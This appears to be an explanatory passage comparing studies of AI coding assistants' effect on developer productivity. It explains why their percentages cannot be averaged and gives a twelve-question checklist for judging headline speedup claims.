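Averaging these studies might seem a good way to get one reliable number, but their percentages describe different things.

| Study | Access randomised? | Increase | What increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Yes | 26% | Pull requests by developers who used Copilot because they were offered it |
| Chen and Stratton | No | 23% | Pull requests in firms that adopted agents, including people who didn't use them |
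| Demirer and colleagues | No | 180% | Commits to public projects, averaged over individual percentage changes |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | No | 24% | Merged pull requests by early users who already had other AI tools |
| Agarwal and colleagues | No | 36% | Monthly commits in projects with no visible earlier AI tool |

The wider literature has the same problem. A systematic review by Wittig and colleagues found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes in 45 papers, while a typical study used about five. Even studies with similar measures disagreed. One study found a significant increase in the time until reviewers approve a pull request, another found a significant decrease, and a third found no clear change.

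Wittig and colleagues considered it infeasible to combine the effect sizes, so they counted how many results were positive, negative or neutral. Of 167 results from studies that explicitly examined productivity, 63% were positive, 10% negative and 23% neutral. These counts don't measure the size of the effects, so twenty studies that each found a 2% gain would outweigh one that found a 40% loss, regardless of the quality of each.

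### How to read "developers 30% faster"

A reader can test a headline like this with a few questions, roughly in this order.

1. Is it 30% less time, which means 43% more work per hour, or only 30% more work per hour?
2. Did anyone measure it, or did developers estimate their own speedup?
3. What did the researchers count? A 30% rise in lines of code is much weaker evidence of useful output than a 30% rise in releases.
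4. What share of the week does the figure cover? If it is 30% less coding time and coding fills 30% of the week, AI frees 9% of the week.
5. Is it a gain over no AI or over older AI tools?
6. Did chance decide which people or tasks got AI, or did the developers choose?
7. Does the figure cover everyone who was offered the tool, or only those who used it? In the Copilot trials, this was the difference between about 5% and 26%.
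8. Who or what is missing? Check for people who refused to work without AI, unfinished tasks and abandoned projects.
9. How wide is the interval, and how close does it come to zero?
10. Which tools did people use, and when?
11. Who did the study? A company that sells the tool may still run a good trial, but look for a plan published in advance and data that others can check.
12. What happened to the work afterwards? Ask how long colleagues spent reviewing it, how much of it needed fixing, and whether anyone used the result.
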